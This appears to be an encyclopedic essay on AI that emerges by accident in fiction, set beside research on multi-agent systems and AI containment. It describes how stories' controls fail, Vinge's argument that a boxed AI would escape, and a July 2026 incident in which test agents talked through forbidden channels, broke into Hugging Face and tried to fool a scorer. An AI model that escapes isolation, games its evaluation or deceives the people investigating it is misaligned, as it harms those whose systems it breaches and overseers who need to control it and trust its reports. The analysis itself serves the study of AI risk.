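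This is accidental emergence only in a limited sense, because the companies intend to build generally capable systems but are surprised by which abilities appear and when. None of the accidental minds in these stories comes about this way, though Vinge's kernel is somewhat similar, since the NSA designed it to grow in power and awareness.

### Many agents instead of one mind

The idea that connecting systems might produce general ability has returned in a new form, because the systems people now connect are already fairly capable. An AI agent is usually a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in several steps. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a group of agents, none of which could do all those tasks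 alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. The group can produce the report even if no member could do it alone. Tomašev and colleagues compare such groups to companies, which do things that none of their employees can do alone.

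Firms will connect the agents for reasons as ordinary as the Lunar Authority's. A cheap specialized agent is good enough for most jobs, so firms will prefer it to an expensive general one and will want their agents to buy services from other people's agents. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which links models to tools and data, make each new connection easier. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later or not at all, but if it becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than people develop precautions.

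The change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces a better program for dividing tasks among the agents. That program could plausibly be Bostrom's missing ingredient. Tomašev and colleagues also think the agents might manage without a central coordinator, by finding and borrowing one another's skills, and that they might hire people for narrow jobs such as physical work while setting the goals themselves.

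Tomašev and colleagues present all this as a hypothesis about future networks, and part of their case is already out of date. They wrote that no single model came close to having the full range of human skills, and that most could manage only programming tasks that would take a person less than three hours. In May 2026, METR, which measures this, put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more. As single models improve, there is less reason to expect a patchwork of them to reach general ability first.

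In experiments, small groups of AI agents have performed better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so a team could not score higher just by using more computation. The best result came from a team with a central coordinator, which scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent on a financial analysis task that divides neatly into parts. The worst came from a team of independent agents, which scored 70 per cent lower on a planning task in which each step depends on the one before.

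Teams do worse because they have to communicate. A single agent can consult all its earlier work, while team members know about each other's work only from messages, and writing and reading those messages uses part of the budget. Mistakes also spread. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams whose members worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams in which a coordinator checked the work. When a single agent could already do more than about 45 per cent of a task, adding others tended to make the result worse.

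Adding copies of the same model runs into a similar limit. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first rises with the number of agents and then falls, while the amount of text they process grows with the square of their number. If every agent reads a message from every other, ten agents need 90 messages for each round of discussion and a hundred need 9,900. Brown's machine, which connects ninety-six billion planets, might have spent all its time processing messages.

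Connecting several agents is sometimes unnecessary. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) shows that one agent with a library of written skills can perform nearly as well as a team of specialists with much less computation, until the library contains too many skills that are easy to confuse. Where one agent does nearly as well, the team's ability came from the specialist knowledge, and dividing it among several agents added little.

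None of these experiments refutes the patchwork hypothesis. They used fixed tasks and mostly small teams, whereas Tomašev and colleagues have in mind a large economy of different agents that can find new partners and buy new tools. Companies can also spend more on a team than on a single agent. But the experiments count against the simplest version of the stories' premise, that more connections always bring a system closer to a mind. Connecting agents helps when the task divides well and something checks the work. Otherwise, it can leave a group less capable than one of its members.

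*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how a useful network might change abruptly. In the model, agents settle into different roles once they coordinate well enough, and the group can then do things it could not do before. An operator could push the group across this threshold by routing messages better or reducing errors in them, without changing any of the agents. Tests of each agent on its own would show nothing new, so Tomašev and colleagues want operators to test the abilities of whole groups and to watch for clusters of agents that begin to work together persistently.

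The threshold in the model comes from its equations, and it is not yet known whether real agents have one. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated on a large scale, but they were already capable before they began exchanging messages, so their cooperation is weak evidence that connection can create general ability where there was none.

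## How control fails in the stories, and where it holds

In ten of these stories people lose control of a machine, or come close to losing it, in ways that are easy to compare.

| Story | What people connected, and why | Who noticed first | Containment measure | Point of failure | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) | Household sets to shared stores of records, for convenience | A maintenance man | Censor circuits | Joe bypasses them, and nobody dares shut down the tank | The maintenance man unplugs Joe and hides him |
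| "Answer" (1954) | The computers of 96 billion planets, to answer a question no single machine could | Its engineers, when it spoke | An off switch | Lightning fuses the switch shut | The machine stays on |
| *The Invisible Boy* (1957) | Changes to one computer, which it probably made itself | Its designer, from old program cards | One authorised operator and a secret combination | The operator leaves his son alone with it | A robot smashes it |
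| "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1965) | The world's telephone exchanges, for automatic worldwide service | A mathematician at lunch | Switching off the satellites | The satellites ignore commands | The radio goes silent |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | Hardware and duties to one computer, to save money | A repair contractor | No telephone number, and a promise to clear jokes in advance | The contractor gives it a telephone line | The Moon wins independence and the computer stops talking |
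| *Colossus* (1966) | Two missile-control computers, so that each side could spy on the other | Its designer and his team | A filter for secrets, then cutting the line | The computers fire missiles until the governments restore the line | The computers rule the world |
| *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) | A space station's equipment to a test system, to see whether people could stop it | The testers, who were expecting trouble | Distance, soldiers and a nuclear bomb | The system survives the soldiers, and the authorities hold back the bomb | The two sides make peace |
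| *True Names* (1981) | Nothing new: a cancelled security program kept running on government computers | Investigators with paper records | Separate military networks | The program is already inside them | Two hackers erase it without knowing what it is |
| WWW trilogy (2009–11) | The internet, for communication | A fifteen-year-old girl | A filter on its packets | The girl and the machine flood the filter | The machine becomes a benefactor |
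| *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | An email tool to a company's internal mail, to save the project | Its developers and an auditor | Removing its code | It alters messages and spreads to other computers | It keeps running, and one developer starts to welcome it |

### Nobody watches the whole system

The first person to notice the AI is rarely the person in charge. On the Moon it is Mannie, a repairman, and in Clarke's story it is a mathematician who doesn't expect his colleagues to take him seriously. The officials above them miss it because they supervise by department, and each department's results look right most of the time. Only someone who compared the departments would see that one machine was behind all of them. Mannie and Gene Keyes, the auditor at Avogadro, have jobs that let them make that comparison.

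Wide monitoring helps. Sawyer's agency WATCH finds Webmind quickly because it watches the internet as a whole. But a discovery also has to reach someone who can act on it, and Mannie keeps his to himself. Forbin's team in *Colossus* do what the Lunar Authority failed to do. They watch one machine closely, notice that its behaviour has changed, and can take their concerns directly to the President. He still approves the link to Guardian because he wants to learn about it.

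### People depend on it before they suspect it

Accidental emergence makes this failure hard to avoid, because people already depend on the system before it has a mind. Leinster's tank has been running the country's business for years when Joe leaves the factory, and nobody in Sawyer's trilogy could do without the internet by the time Webmind appears. By the time anyone has a reason to switch the system off, doing so would be a disaster. The owners of TITAN, the network in Hogan's novel, know what is wrong with it and still can't face going back to a simpler one.

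Clarke's engineers are in a better position to shut the system down, since hardly anyone relies on the new satellites yet. They lose because the network acts faster than they do. A less disruptive shutdown would have removed their reason to hesitate, but it would not have given them more time.

People also come to depend on Webmind and ELOPe in a new way after noticing them. The two do so much good that some of the people who wanted them gone change their minds. This may be sensible, since both seem to prevent wars. But by the time Mike Williams begins to appreciate ELOPe, it has spread too widely for a simple shutdown, so he is partly accepting what he can no longer easily change.

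### The off switch depends on the machine

Colossus has no off switch because its builders decided against one. Most of the other machines can be switched off only if they cooperate. Clarke's engineers can reach the satellites only by sending them commands. At Avogadro, the power cables and switches all work, but ELOPe controls the email people would use to arrange a shutdown.

Controls tend to hold when the machine can't reach them. Mr Korlanovitch ends Joe's first crime wave by turning off a household appliance. In *The Invisible Boy*, Merrinoe keeps the combination in his head and refuses to give it up even when the computer has his son. The screw commission's paper records in *True Names* stay accurate because they are also out of the machine's reach. These controls are crude, and each does only one job, so keeping the combination secret doesn't protect Merrinoe's son.

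### Somebody approves a useful link

The Americans allow Colossus its line because they want to learn about Guardian. Mannie installs Mike's telephone so he can talk to Mike without going to the machine room, and David Ryan gives ELOPe the company's internal mail because he needs servers. In each case, they can say exactly what they will gain from the link but not what they might lose, so the argument for it always sounds better.

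Colossus asks for a line to Guardian, and Mike himself suggests using a telephone. These requests are a clearer warning than most characters in these stories get, because nobody had told either computer to want a connection. Forbin's team at least treat the request as odd and check whether Colossus will stop asking when told to. They would have learned more by listing what Colossus could do with a transmitter besides talk to Guardian. Mannie doesn't make such a list either, although Mike already runs all the other telephones on the Moon.

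Links are also easier to make than to undo. Once Mannie connects Mike's private line, Mike makes sure no technician can remove it. When the two governments try to undo the link they made, the Soviet Union loses an oil complex and a town.

### The insiders take its side

Isolating a machine depends on people to enforce it, and in these stories those people befriend the machine. Mannie becomes sure that Mike has a mind only after a week of odd questions, and Caitlin teaches Webmind to read. Anyone who spends long enough with a machine to recognise a mind in it is likely to grow fond of it, so the person best placed to recognise that mind is a poor choice to guard it. Mannie gives Mike his phone line, and Caitlin helps to defeat the filter that would have killed Webmind.

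Some characters help the machines for reasons other than fondness. Leinster's narrator keeps Joe in his cellar partly because Joe could make him rich, and Merrinoe's son helps the computer because it has hypnotised him. The helpers also don't always know what they are helping with. LibraryCat's synopsis of Heinlein's novel describes Mike as committed to the revolution "for reasons of his own", and his fellow conspirators never look into those reasons very hard, because they are winning and he is good company.

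Most of these insiders turn out to have judged the machine fairly well. But their evidence was weak, because a machine that wanted their help for a worse purpose would have been just as pleasant.

### A partial shutdown provokes it

The two governments in *Colossus* cut the line between the computers but leave both in control of their missiles. WATCH tries its filter at a single switching centre, which alerts Webmind while he can still use the rest of the internet to fight back. Dyer's team raise the pressure on Spartacus in steps, and it learns from each one. In all three stories, the machine finds out what people intend and can still respond.

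People shouldn't always try to switch everything off at once. A careful engineer would test a filter at one site first, and the engineers in Brown's "Answer" failed because they never started small. The order of the steps matters more than whether they happen all at once. If the Americans had been able to disarm the missiles before cutting the line, Colossus could have done little in response.

The machine must also have a reason to stay on. Joe doesn't resist when Mr Korlanovitch turns him off, because he only wants to provide a good service and doesn't think of protecting himself. A government that doesn't know a machine's goals can't predict whether the machine will resist a partial shutdown.

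### Containment by law in Neuromancer

Sawyer's American agency has a secret protocol for dealing with an AI, but nobody in the ten stories relies on a public law limiting how clever a machine may become. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) has such a law, and police to enforce it. LitCharts' *Turing Police* describes them as an international agency that stops AIs from growing too powerful or self-aware, and says they are named after the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 for telling a machine from a human.

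The law allows a lot below that limit. According to the William Gibson Wiki, AIs about as intelligent as dogs are sold as very expensive pets, while the few smarter ones work mostly for armies and corporations. An AI can even hold citizenship. One character says the thoughts of an AI called Wintermute have Swiss citizenship, but a rich family, the Tessier-Ashpools, owns its software and the mainframe it runs on.

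The blog post *Ahead of curve* (2023) quotes a passage in which the recorded personality of a dead hacker explains that the police will wipe any AI the moment it works out how to make itself smarter. He says, "Every AI ever built has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead." Gibson's lawmakers have required an off switch in every machine from the start, whereas the builders in *Colossus* removed theirs to make their machine more useful.

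The limits also keep Wintermute apart from a second AI, Neuromancer. According to George Mason University's *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues*, Marie-France, a founder of the family, had both AIs built and planned to merge the family with them into a single hive mind. The Turing police apparently would not allow it. Wintermute, the planner of the pair, has a built-in need to join with Neuromancer, which has the personality. Wintermute can't remove its own restraints, so it hires people to do it. Case, a hacker, breaks through the electronic defences, while Molly, a mercenary, goes after a password that a family member has to speak aloud. The two AIs merge into a mind that spans the whole computer network.

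The law fails because it targets AIs that improve themselves, and here human burglars do the improving. The dead hacker admits that he couldn't tell a move by the company from a move by its AI, and a police officer would have the same trouble. Turing agents catch Case before the break-in, which is better detection than in most of the stories about accidental AI, but Wintermute kills them with the machinery around them. The police also have less hold over Case than his employer does, because a slow poison planted in him will end his career unless he finishes the job.

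The password, like Merrinoe's combination in *The Invisible Boy*, is kept in a human memory, where no program can read it. This protection depends on the person who holds the secret. Merrinoe holds out, but Lady 3Jane gives up the password after some persuasion and pressure. Neuromancer itself is a more surprising obstacle, because it doesn't want the merger and tries to stop Case. The university's notes suggest that it may be following its programming or may simply want to survive. Its resistance gave the law unplanned support, but not enough to prevent the merger.

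Marie-France built the AIs with the merger in mind, so this is not accidental emergence. Everyone in the novel knows that the AIs are clever and that joining them could be dangerous, and dependence and inattention play little part in what goes wrong. Gibson's law is a reasonable answer to those two problems because it makes somebody responsible for checking, but it is much weaker against people who know about the danger and want the link anyway.

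It would also have missed Mike. Police can inspect the AIs that owners declare, but the Lunar Authority would truthfully have declared Mike as a computer for freight and payroll. To catch an accidental mind, the Turing police would also have to inspect large ordinary systems, and reinspect them as the owners added to them.

### Refusing to connect in Battlestar Galactica

The television series *Battlestar Galactica*, a remake of a 1978 series, began with a miniseries in 2003. Its enemies are the Cylons, machines that rebelled against the people who built them as servants. After forty years of peace the Cylons return and attack humanity's twelve home planets. Battlestar Wiki's *Colonial Computer History* describes a standing order by William Adama, commander of the old warship *Galactica*, that nobody may network the ship's computers, and the ship survives because of it.

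The other ships had gradually given up this precaution. During the first war people abandoned networks because the Cylons could get into them. According to Battlestar Wiki, they brought integrated systems back as they became more confident of their security, then installed a new navigation program across the fleet for convenience. Its designer, Gaius Baltar, had a lover who was secretly a Cylon. According to the wiki's *Colonial Defense Mainframe*, she used him to gain access to the program and the fleet's databases, and the finished program contained a backdoor. The miniseries repeats two failures from the older stories, in that people connect systems because it is useful and an insider helps the machines, although Baltar didn't know whom he was helping.

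When the attack comes, ships shut down "as if a switch were flipped", in a phrase Battlestar Wiki quotes. *Galactica* has also received a copy of the program, but an officer tells Baltar that it has never been loaded into memory because the ship's computers aren't networked. *Making sense of Battlestar Galactica's network ban*, a discussion on a question-and-answer site, reproduces the dialogue.

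Adama's rule keeps hostile machines out, but the Lunar Authority needed to contain a machine it already had. Separate computers would have served both purposes, since Mike would have had much less to take over, whatever went on inside him.

The isolation has considerable drawbacks, especially for the crew. Before the attack, Laura Roslin, the education secretary, asks for a computer network for students on board, and Adama refuses, according to Battlestar Wiki. To travel faster than light, the ship needs a direct order from the commander, complex calculations on dedicated computers and double-checking by a large part of the crew, according to Sci-fi Interfaces' *Captain's Board*. The same site's *Report Card* gives the interfaces a C because their bluntness makes unnecessary work for the people using them. By the time of the attack, the navy considers the ship obsolete and is about to turn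 it into a museum. TribLive's *Battlestar Galactica gets a high tech update* quotes a guide who tells visitors that the ship's builders were so frightened that they "literally looked backward for protection".

Adama's crew can at least work their ship by hand. An essay that Slashdot quotes blames the fleet's defeat partly on crews who had lost the habit of fighting without networks. Dependence is also a problem in Leinster's and Hogan's stories. People can cope with switching off a system if they have kept practising without it, but most organisations would rather spend that time on something else.

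The rule is broken in the episode "Scattered" (2005), when *Galactica* loses the civilian ships it is protecting and its separate computers are too slow to locate them in time. Adama is badly wounded, so his deputy has to decide, and he lets an officer link several computers behind layers of protective software. The Cylons break in, and although the officer gets his answer and disconnects, they have left something behind. Fans on Battlestar Wiki's *Talk:Command Navigation Program/Archive 1* point to a later episode in which a Cylon virus is active on the ship, although nobody loaded Baltar's program. The deputy had a stronger reason for his link than the President in *Colossus* had for his, and it is hard to say he was wrong, since the ship found the fleet.

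SlashFilm's *Why Some Of Battlestar Galactica's Technology Seems Unadvanced* remarks that the series proves Adama right about networks. The series does this by giving him an enemy that attacks through them. Against an enemy that relied on numbers and speed, the newer ships might have done better. Luck also played a part, since a second warship, *Pegasus*, survived with its computers offline at the right moment. Adama's caution protected his crew and the roughly fifty thousand people who escaped with them, but one isolated ship could not save the planets, whose defences were on the network.

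### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of AI systems in a way that resembles parts of these stories. It was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, using agents that it meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

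OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

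Nobody at OpenAI decided to connect these agents. In Clarke's and Sawyer's stories, by contrast, people build the network on purpose and only the mind is unplanned. AM, the war computer in Harlan Ellison's story, is a closer match because it links itself together without asking anybody. Wijk and colleagues found that together the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone.

The discovery also came late. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs accidentally wiped the messages, but the agents started again within days. OpenAI's security staff did not receive the alert that led them to the cause until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. Axios' *OpenAI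 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. As in the Lunar Authority, one part of the organisation had the evidence and another part had the job of responding.

OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, though OpenAI improved the monitors after the event, when it knew what to look for.

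The agents differed from the stories' accidental minds in what they were and what they wanted. OpenAI had trained them to be capable and persistent before any of them sent a message, and no new mind woke up when they connected. They were trying to pass a test, and many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had misunderstood it, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores. They were much more like TITAN, which bombarded a ridge because engineers wanted it gone, than like Clarke's newborn network or Mike.

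The agents did call themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and some risked their own tasks to get information for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes a METR employee outside the investigation calling them a "complex mini-society". A society is still different from a single mind, and OpenAI reports that agents got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause, and in some cases declined to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. The telephone exchanges in Clarke's story have no choice about joining in.

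The agents in the incident did damage without the self-awareness that most of the stories treat as the turning point, so its absence is not reassuring. CyberScoop reports OpenAI's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the match between what the models pursue and what their makers intend, as of security. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six months earlier, though this is one researcher's impression and not a measurement.

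The investigators also had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had lied. Keyes avoids this difficulty at Avogadro by printing everything out.

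## How the stories have been used in arguments about AI risk

In 1993, twelve years after publishing *True Names*, Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium that people would soon create something far more intelligent than the Mailman, the AI in that story. Vinge, who also taught computer science, meant this as a forecast. Others have since used stories about AI that emerges by accident as analogies and warnings, and some researchers now suspect that such stories make real AI systems behave worse.

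### A novelist makes a forecast

Vinge (1993) predicted in *Technological Singularity* that people would create an intelligence greater than their own within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he expected the old ways of predicting human affairs to fail after it.

Vernor Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Developers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks "and their associated users" might wake up. People and computers might become so closely connected that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect. The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence so soon because hardware was improving steadily.

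The second route resembles Clarke's telephone network, but Vinge counts the users as part of what wakes up, whereas Clarke's subscribers only answer the phone. Intelligence doesn't have to arise from switches in Vinge's network, because millions of its parts are already intelligent. That makes the idea more plausible than Clarke's but also vaguer, since it could describe any large organization. In a mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan argued that language, money, writing and law had already produced a Singularity of this kind. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought it had happened centuries ago.

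Vinge expected the event to surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that their previous models were all catatonic and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". If enough everyday objects contained networked computers by then, he added, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened". This doesn't commit Vinge to accidental emergence, because he described only how the event may "seem", and a single capable program that took over all those devices would look the same to their owners as a network waking up by itself.

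Vinge also explains how his forecast could be wrong. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants thought that hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. But some suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believe, which might leave the computers of the time ten billion times too weak. In that case, Vinge writes, progress would level off and nothing would ever wake up. He calls a humanlike mind that runs slowly on weak hardware a "farfetched possibility." The Mailman is such a mind, so Vinge had little confidence, as a forecaster, in the idea behind his own plot.

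### The fast-thinking prisoner

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming. But he argued that people could confine them, then examine and use their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine themselves as the machine, locked at home with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of its own time, he said, a machine in that position would almost certainly think of a way to escape.

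At that ratio, five years in the house pass in less than three minutes outside. Vinge expects such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of its own time. This is only what he calls "weak superhumanity", an ordinary mind running fast. He doubts that a thousand years of a dog's thoughts would add up to one human insight, and a "strongly" superhuman mind might differ from ours as much as ours differs from a dog's.

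A prisoner can't escape just by having time to think. He could plan for 57,000 years in a sealed vault and still be there. Vinge's prisoner has a better chance because he can communicate with his masters. He thinks so much faster than they do that he can spend a month polishing each sentence, but if a master takes ten seconds to answer, he waits nearly four months for the reply. He also can't learn about the outside world faster than his masters let him.

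So the thought experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Vinge's: the danger lies in what passes between the machine and its keepers. Drexler proposes controlling that exchange. A machine that may only answer yes or no to engineering questions would be much easier to guard than one that writes programs for its keepers to run, but it would also be much less useful.

Vinge's better argument is about competition. People could try to build rules into the machine's mind, but he thinks any rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competitors would favour the more dangerous kind. Competition can also defeat confinement, because a machine doesn't need to escape if its owners let it out to keep up with a rival, as the President does when he approves Colossus's link to Guardian.

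In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) questioned the picture of AI that such thought experiments rely on. He said that early discussions had to extrapolate from human thinking because the AI of the time was rudimentary, and that researchers should now use evidence from real systems. Vinge's prisoner, for example, is a human being in a house. In a longer 2019 report, Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a limited task, with no single agent that wants to get out. This is a useful correction, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also had limited tasks, and they didn't need a general wish for freedom to leave their isolation.

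### Thirteen replies

The economist Robin Hanson wanted a critical examination of Vinge's argument, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Drexler was invited but did not comment.

Vinge noted in his answers that the commenters objected most often to his claim that people could not understand superhuman minds, which he had compared to goldfish trying to understand us. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already understand a good deal about minds unlike their own. Vinge kept his intuition but admitted that he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. The disagreement matters for containment because people who can't understand anything about an AI can't predict what it will try.

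Other commenters doubted that thinking quickly would change the world quickly. The philosopher Max More pointed out that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, thought that superhuman minds would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge answered that such minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

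The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would want to rule, noting that Richard Feynman, for all his intelligence, never ran for president. Nick Bostrom thought a machine's goals would depend on its makers. To him, the only implausible thing about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches was that nobody would have much reason to build one. Hogan's TITAN suggests that Bostrom's reassurance is incomplete, because TITAN's owners never chose to have it bombard their own engineers.

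During the open debate that followed in 1998, Vinge ranked his scenarios, though he called it "really foolish" to bet. He considered a very sudden takeoff through many small connected systems most likely, but did not say that connecting systems would be enough to cause it. He ranked second the possibility of no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage such complexity.

Hanson eventually gave up on a focused debate. He had hoped Vinge would defend a specific claim about timing and speed, but concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Vinge preferred to explore several incompatible scenarios at once, as a novelist can, and remarked that he might have put one of his claims into the mouth of a character, "which is always safer".

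### Clarke's story as an analogy

Markoff (2009) opened *The Coming Superbrain*, a *New York Times* article about the Singularity, with Skynet. A new *Terminator* film was in cinemas at the time. He traced the idea of a self-aware system emerging from billions of connected computers at least as far back as "Dial F for Frankenstein". He dated the story to 1961, and History of Information may have taken that doubtful date from him.

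The comparison explains where the idea came from, but not whether it is true. Markoff soon moves on from it. Most of the people he then discusses, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researchers Hugo de Garis and Eliezer Yudkowsky, are concerned with machines that people would build on purpose. Only Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, stays close to Clarke's idea. He wrote about a "global brain", in which the planet's connected computers might one day act together, but was unsure how soon it would arrive. A reader could easily think they were all worried about the same event.

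In Edge's *Because*, the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld calls the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 "the birth cry of a network coming to life" and finds it eerily like the moment in Clarke's story when the telephones ring. The Dow Jones index dropped rapidly and recovered nearly 600 points between 2.42 and 2.50 that afternoon. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent.

His essay, which is about causes rather than minds, argues that an event in a complex system can come from a web of interactions, none of which is *the* cause. Regulators identified a mutual fund's $4 billion sale as the trigger of a crash, but in his view they could not explain in detail why the sale led to it. Clarke's engineers are in a similar position over lunch, since each accident has a local explanation and they see the pattern only when they put the accidents together.

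Goldenfeld makes the crash sound more mysterious than it was. According to the regulators' report of September 2010, the fund's program sold contracts at a rate that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. Clarke's mathematician needed a chain reaction like this to support his comparison with uranium, but he never described one.

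The report also describes a control that worked, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange that stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which their price began to recover. It worked without anyone having to decide what was wrong with the market or whether it was alive. The crash is good evidence that connected programs can do sudden, unintended damage, but it doesn't support the idea that connecting them produces a mind, because the trading programs were no cleverer afterwards.

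### Yudkowsky's objection to fictional evidence

Fictional evidence is a story that someone treats as an observation of real events. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people immediately mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They don't believe the films, and he notes that viewers didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, when Skynet was supposed to attack. But in his view they reason as if the attack had happened on another planet and might happen again here.

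One of his reasons for rejecting this is that stories don't contain probabilities. A forecaster can give an outcome a 30 per cent chance or admit to not knowing, while a novelist has to choose one outcome and add details. Each detail makes the whole scenario less likely, but readers remember it under a single name, such as Skynet, so it feels like one assumption.

Yudkowsky also objects to starting with a film, even to refute it. The number of possible futures is enormous, and most of the work is finding the few that deserve attention. Somebody who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that work. The film also leads them to ask next who will win the war, and makes it harder to imagine a machine that prevents any war from starting.

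Yudkowsky also caught himself treating a novel by Vinge as evidence. Somebody had argued that Vinge didn't expect brain–computer links to increase intelligence much, because an advanced character in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that the character was fictional and was weak because Vinge needed him to be.

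The computer scientist Amnon Eden helped to edit *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection that treats the Singularity as a set of claims for scientists and philosophers to assess. In a 2016 report for policymakers, he tried to separate the serious arguments from the fallacies and misconceptions surrounding them. On this approach, researchers can test whether an AI system resists being switched off under stated conditions, and the result doesn't depend on the plot of *The Terminator*.

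These objections rule out using a story to show that something is likely, but a story may still show that something is possible. Hogan's ridge shows that a machine can endanger people without hating them, and the reasoning applies outside the novel because real orders leave things out too. The reasoning behind Brown's lightning bolt would not work outside its story. Vinge's prisoner is also fiction, though very short, and readers can judge it in the same way, by checking the steps.

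Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay made this defence. One argued that people who never read science fiction tend to imagine the future as the present with jetpacks, because they have seen only one version of it. Another would cite a directly relevant story, but warned that a vivid example makes a danger seem more probable as well as clearer. That side effect is hard to avoid, so a writer who uses a story to introduce a possibility should argue separately for how likely it is.

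In the 1998 discussion of Vinge, Mitchell Porter suggested using scenarios more systematically, by listing the questions on which they differ and drawing up a table with a cell for every combination of answers. Empty cells would show which possibilities nobody had worked out. Vinge thought a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell, though writers have reasons to avoid some of them. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Someone who relied on stories to find neglected dangers would therefore tend to miss those that make dull stories.

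### A story with references

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) to show how a sudden takeover might follow from the machine-learning research of the time. A researcher at a large technology company starts an automated search for better models. One of these, HQU, turns out to be far more capable than anyone intended, an accident like that of Vinge's imaginary researchers, who were only tweaking parameters. HQU escapes and spreads across the internet.

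HQU gets its purpose from its training text, which includes a discussion of an evil AI called Clippy, named after the paperclip-shaped assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office. While predicting what Clippy would say next, HQU notices that Clippy's situation closely resembles its own. It considers the possibility that it is Clippy and begins to act accordingly.

Branwen links many of the steps in his story to research papers. Readers can therefore check whether anyone has demonstrated a given ability, which is impossible with Heinlein's neuristors, and later readers can see which steps have held up. The links make the story a much better argument that each step is possible, but they add little about how likely the whole sequence is. If a plot had twenty independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of working, all twenty would work only about 36 per cent of the time. Branwen also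 chose the papers that his plot needed.

### Do stories change what people decide?

Many writers assume that fiction shapes AI policy, but the evidence varies in quality. In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, based on a project with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. It found that English-language stories concentrate on humanlike robots and extreme outcomes, and warned that this could distort public debate, research and regulation. The warning is a reasonable inference rather than a finding, since the project didn't compare people who knew the stories with people who didn't.

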